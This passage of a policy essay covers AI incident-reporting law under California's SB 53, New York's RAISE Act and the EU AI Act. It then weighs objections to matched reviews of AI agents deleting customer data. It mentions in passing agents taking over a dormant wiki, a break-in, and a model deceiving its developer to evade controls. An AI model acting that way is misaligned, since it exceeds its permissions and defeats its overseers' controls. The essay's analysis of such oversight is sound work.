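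California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York adopted the same definition in the final version of its RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027. Most of the 40 imaginary deletions would fall outside all these laws.

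Lawyers also disagree about where the threshold lies. OpenAI filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, but Hennis doubts that the event met the legal definition. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that similar events in future may not be. If cautious companies report doubtful cases and others don't, the cautious ones will appear to have more incidents.

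*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, mainly about how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices. It would help if the Commission also asked how many runs took place under the same conditions and requested a small random sample of them. Few governments are further ahead. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

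### Practical objections

If two coders each spend half an hour on each of the 200 cases, the deletion review will take 200 hours. That is a lot for a small company, but comparison cases take much less time than incidents because coders don't have to investigate a cause. They need to record only the practice and the features used for matching. A company that logs its approval settings automatically could do much of this with a database query.

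Customers may object to strangers reading their logs, especially when they have done nothing wrong. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people can sometimes identify individuals even after names are removed. But an outside analyst doesn't need the logs, because the company's own staff can code the cases and pass on only the counts, as in the table of results above. Counts for very small groups could still let someone identify a customer, so the company may have to merge those groups.

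Trade secrets are harder to protect, because a useful comparison may require several rival companies to pool their data. Wei and Heim note that AI developers have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. A neutral body could hold the records, as NASA does for aviation, but companies may not take part. Only 23 of about 800 US railways joined a similar scheme run by NASA. Regulators may therefore need to require a minimum set of figures, such as the number of runs and how many had each main safeguard.

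A matched review also creates legal risk. If a company finds that missing approval triples the odds of losing data, a customer's lawyer may ask why the company didn't act sooner. Wei and Heim warn that firms fearing lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. They cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Companies that sign the EU code agree that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but that probably wouldn't stop a customer from suing. Legislators could protect the analysis while leaving the underlying logs available to courts, so that injured customers could still prove their case.

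Finally, a company can't leave a dangerous agent running while a reviewer draws samples. It should first restore the data, withdraw the agent's permissions and add any safeguard that looks likely to help. On the same day, it should save the logs and settings from the incident and from a random sample of similar deployments, before anyone changes them. The matched study can follow weeks or months later. If it suggests that the emergency safeguard does little, the company can reconsider the safeguard.

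If the company is unsure whether requiring approval is worth the trouble, it could introduce the requirement to teams in random order over two months. Comparing teams that already had it with those still waiting would avoid most confounding problems. But at 40 incidents a year, the company would see only about seven in two months, so it would have to count every deletion of wanted data, including those that someone reversed in time.
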